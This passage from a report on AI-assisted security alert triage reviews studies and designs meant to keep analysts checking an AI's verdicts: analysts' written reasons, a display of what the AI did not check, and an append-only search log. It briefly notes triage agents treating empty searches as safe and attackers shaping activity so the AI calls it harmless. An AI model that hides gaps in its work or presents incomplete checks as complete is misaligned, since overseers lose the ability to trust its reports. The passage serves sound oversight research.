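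These results are promising because half of the participants were analysts, but they do not directly measure over-reliance. Rajhans reports accuracy across all alerts, without separating out the ones the AI got wrong. The combined style also had the highest "trust calibration" score, but that score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so a high score could mean they trusted it too much.

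### Analysts often can't say why they are right

Some designs have analysts write down a reason before they close an alert. This is a good check only if people who reach the right verdict can usually explain it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested this in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* with 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC. Each analyst had 30 minutes to judge whether six real cases from their own SOC were true or false alarms, using their normal tools and no AI, and explained each verdict in their own words.

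The analysts gave the correct verdict in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but they also gave a valid reason for it in only 22 of the 72 (31%). Reviewers generally accepted a reason if it showed that the analyst understood the cause or if it would help a colleague.

| Case | Correct verdicts, of 12 | Valid reasons, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' permitted network traffic | 11 | 1 |
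| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined malicious script | 10 | 4 |

The valid reasons in this table add up to 23, one more than the paper's total. More seriously, the paper classes the Windows case as a false alarm but calls it a true alarm in a footnote. If the footnote is right, the analysts were correct in 75% of decisions, not 83%. The paper classes four of the six cases as false alarms, so calling every case a false alarm would have been correct 67% of the time.

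Some invalid reasons just repeated the alert's name, and another said only that the action had been prevented, so it was OK. Analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly everything they wanted was in the logs or the organisation's device database. The best performers compared several log fields with that database. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted who would give good reasons.

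Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. Most analysts also said they had too little time. The study covers one SOC and six cases, so the 31% may not apply elsewhere, but it provides direct evidence from working analysts on the kind of alerts they handle every day.

A "reason for closing" box is a poor test of whether an analyst has checked an alert, because the analyst can enter "normal activity" after a careful investigation or none at all. A manager who rejected every decision that lacked a valid reason would reject more than half of the correct ones. An AI trained on these reasons would learn many that were wrong or too vague to use.

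An analyst who closes an alert because it feels normal may also struggle to notice when an AI gives a false reason, since she may have no specific reason of her own to compare it with. The study did not test this. It would probably be better to ask her to select the record that supports her verdict, such as the database entry that identifies the company's scanner, because a reviewer could check it more easily than a written explanation. Analysts gave the most valid reasons in the scanner case, where one such fact settled the matter.

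### Stating what the AI did not check

Triage agents tend to treat an empty search as a sign of safety, and an analyst who sees only the verdict can't tell that this has happened. A better display would list the gaps beside a "harmless" verdict. For the Singapore login, it might look like this:

- **Checked:** 30 days of logins and the company's VPN list.
- **Found nothing:** a search for other accounts that used the Singapore address.
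- **Failed:** a search of the email logs, which timed out.
- **Not available:** logs from the employee's laptop after 08:40.

The analyst could then repeat the failed search before closing the alert. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025) proposes a similar display, with warnings about missing data, a list of the sources the AI used and one line on what to check next. The paper points out that attackers can shape their activity so that the AI explains it as harmless. They can also suppress logs, which is a reason to treat missing logs as suspicious. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

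Software can already collect much of this information. AIDA, the triage agent that Tsegai and colleagues built, keeps a record of its searches that it can add to but not delete from. Ordinary software writes the search results into this record, so the list of failed searches doesn't depend on the language model's memory or honesty. The researchers didn't test whether showing analysts the record helps them catch attacks that AIDA misses.

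A list of gaps can include only those the software can detect. The software can report that a search failed, but not that the AI searched for the wrong thing. A long list could also add to analysts' fatigue if most of the gaps don't matter, so it should probably include only those that could change the verdict.

The South Florida study suggests that analysts can fill such gaps. On 12 tickets, they added details about a device, user or message that the co-pilot's searches had missed. But on 26 tickets, they deleted the co-pilot's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. They may have resolved the uncertainty themselves, for example with their knowledge of the campus network, but anyone who later audited those tickets would not know there had been any doubt. The SOC should keep the original list of gaps even if the analyst removes it from the final report.

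### Strength of evidence and conflicts between designs

The table ranks the designs by how well the evidence supports them as ways to keep people checking.

| Design | Main evidence | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement before verdict | Randomised experiments, with mixed results | Online workers; security analysts for hiding verdicts |
| Evidence that is cheap to check | Maze experiments; greater use of one co-pilot | Online workers; analysts in one SOC |
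| Counterfactual explanations | One small experiment | 12 analysts and 12 students |
| Confidence matched to costs | Simulation | Nobody |
| List of what the AI did not check | Proposals | Nobody |

Plain written reasons are not in the table because little evidence shows that they encourage checking, and some suggests that they reduce it.

Some of these designs conflict. An analyst who answers before seeing the AI's work gives an independent opinion but loses much of the time the AI would have saved. Showing her the AI's evidence first is faster, but she is then likely to miss whatever the AI missed. A low threshold for escalation catches more attacks but lengthens the queue, so analysts have less time to check each alert.

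In the meal experiment, people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A SOC that chooses the display its analysts like best could therefore discourage them from checking.
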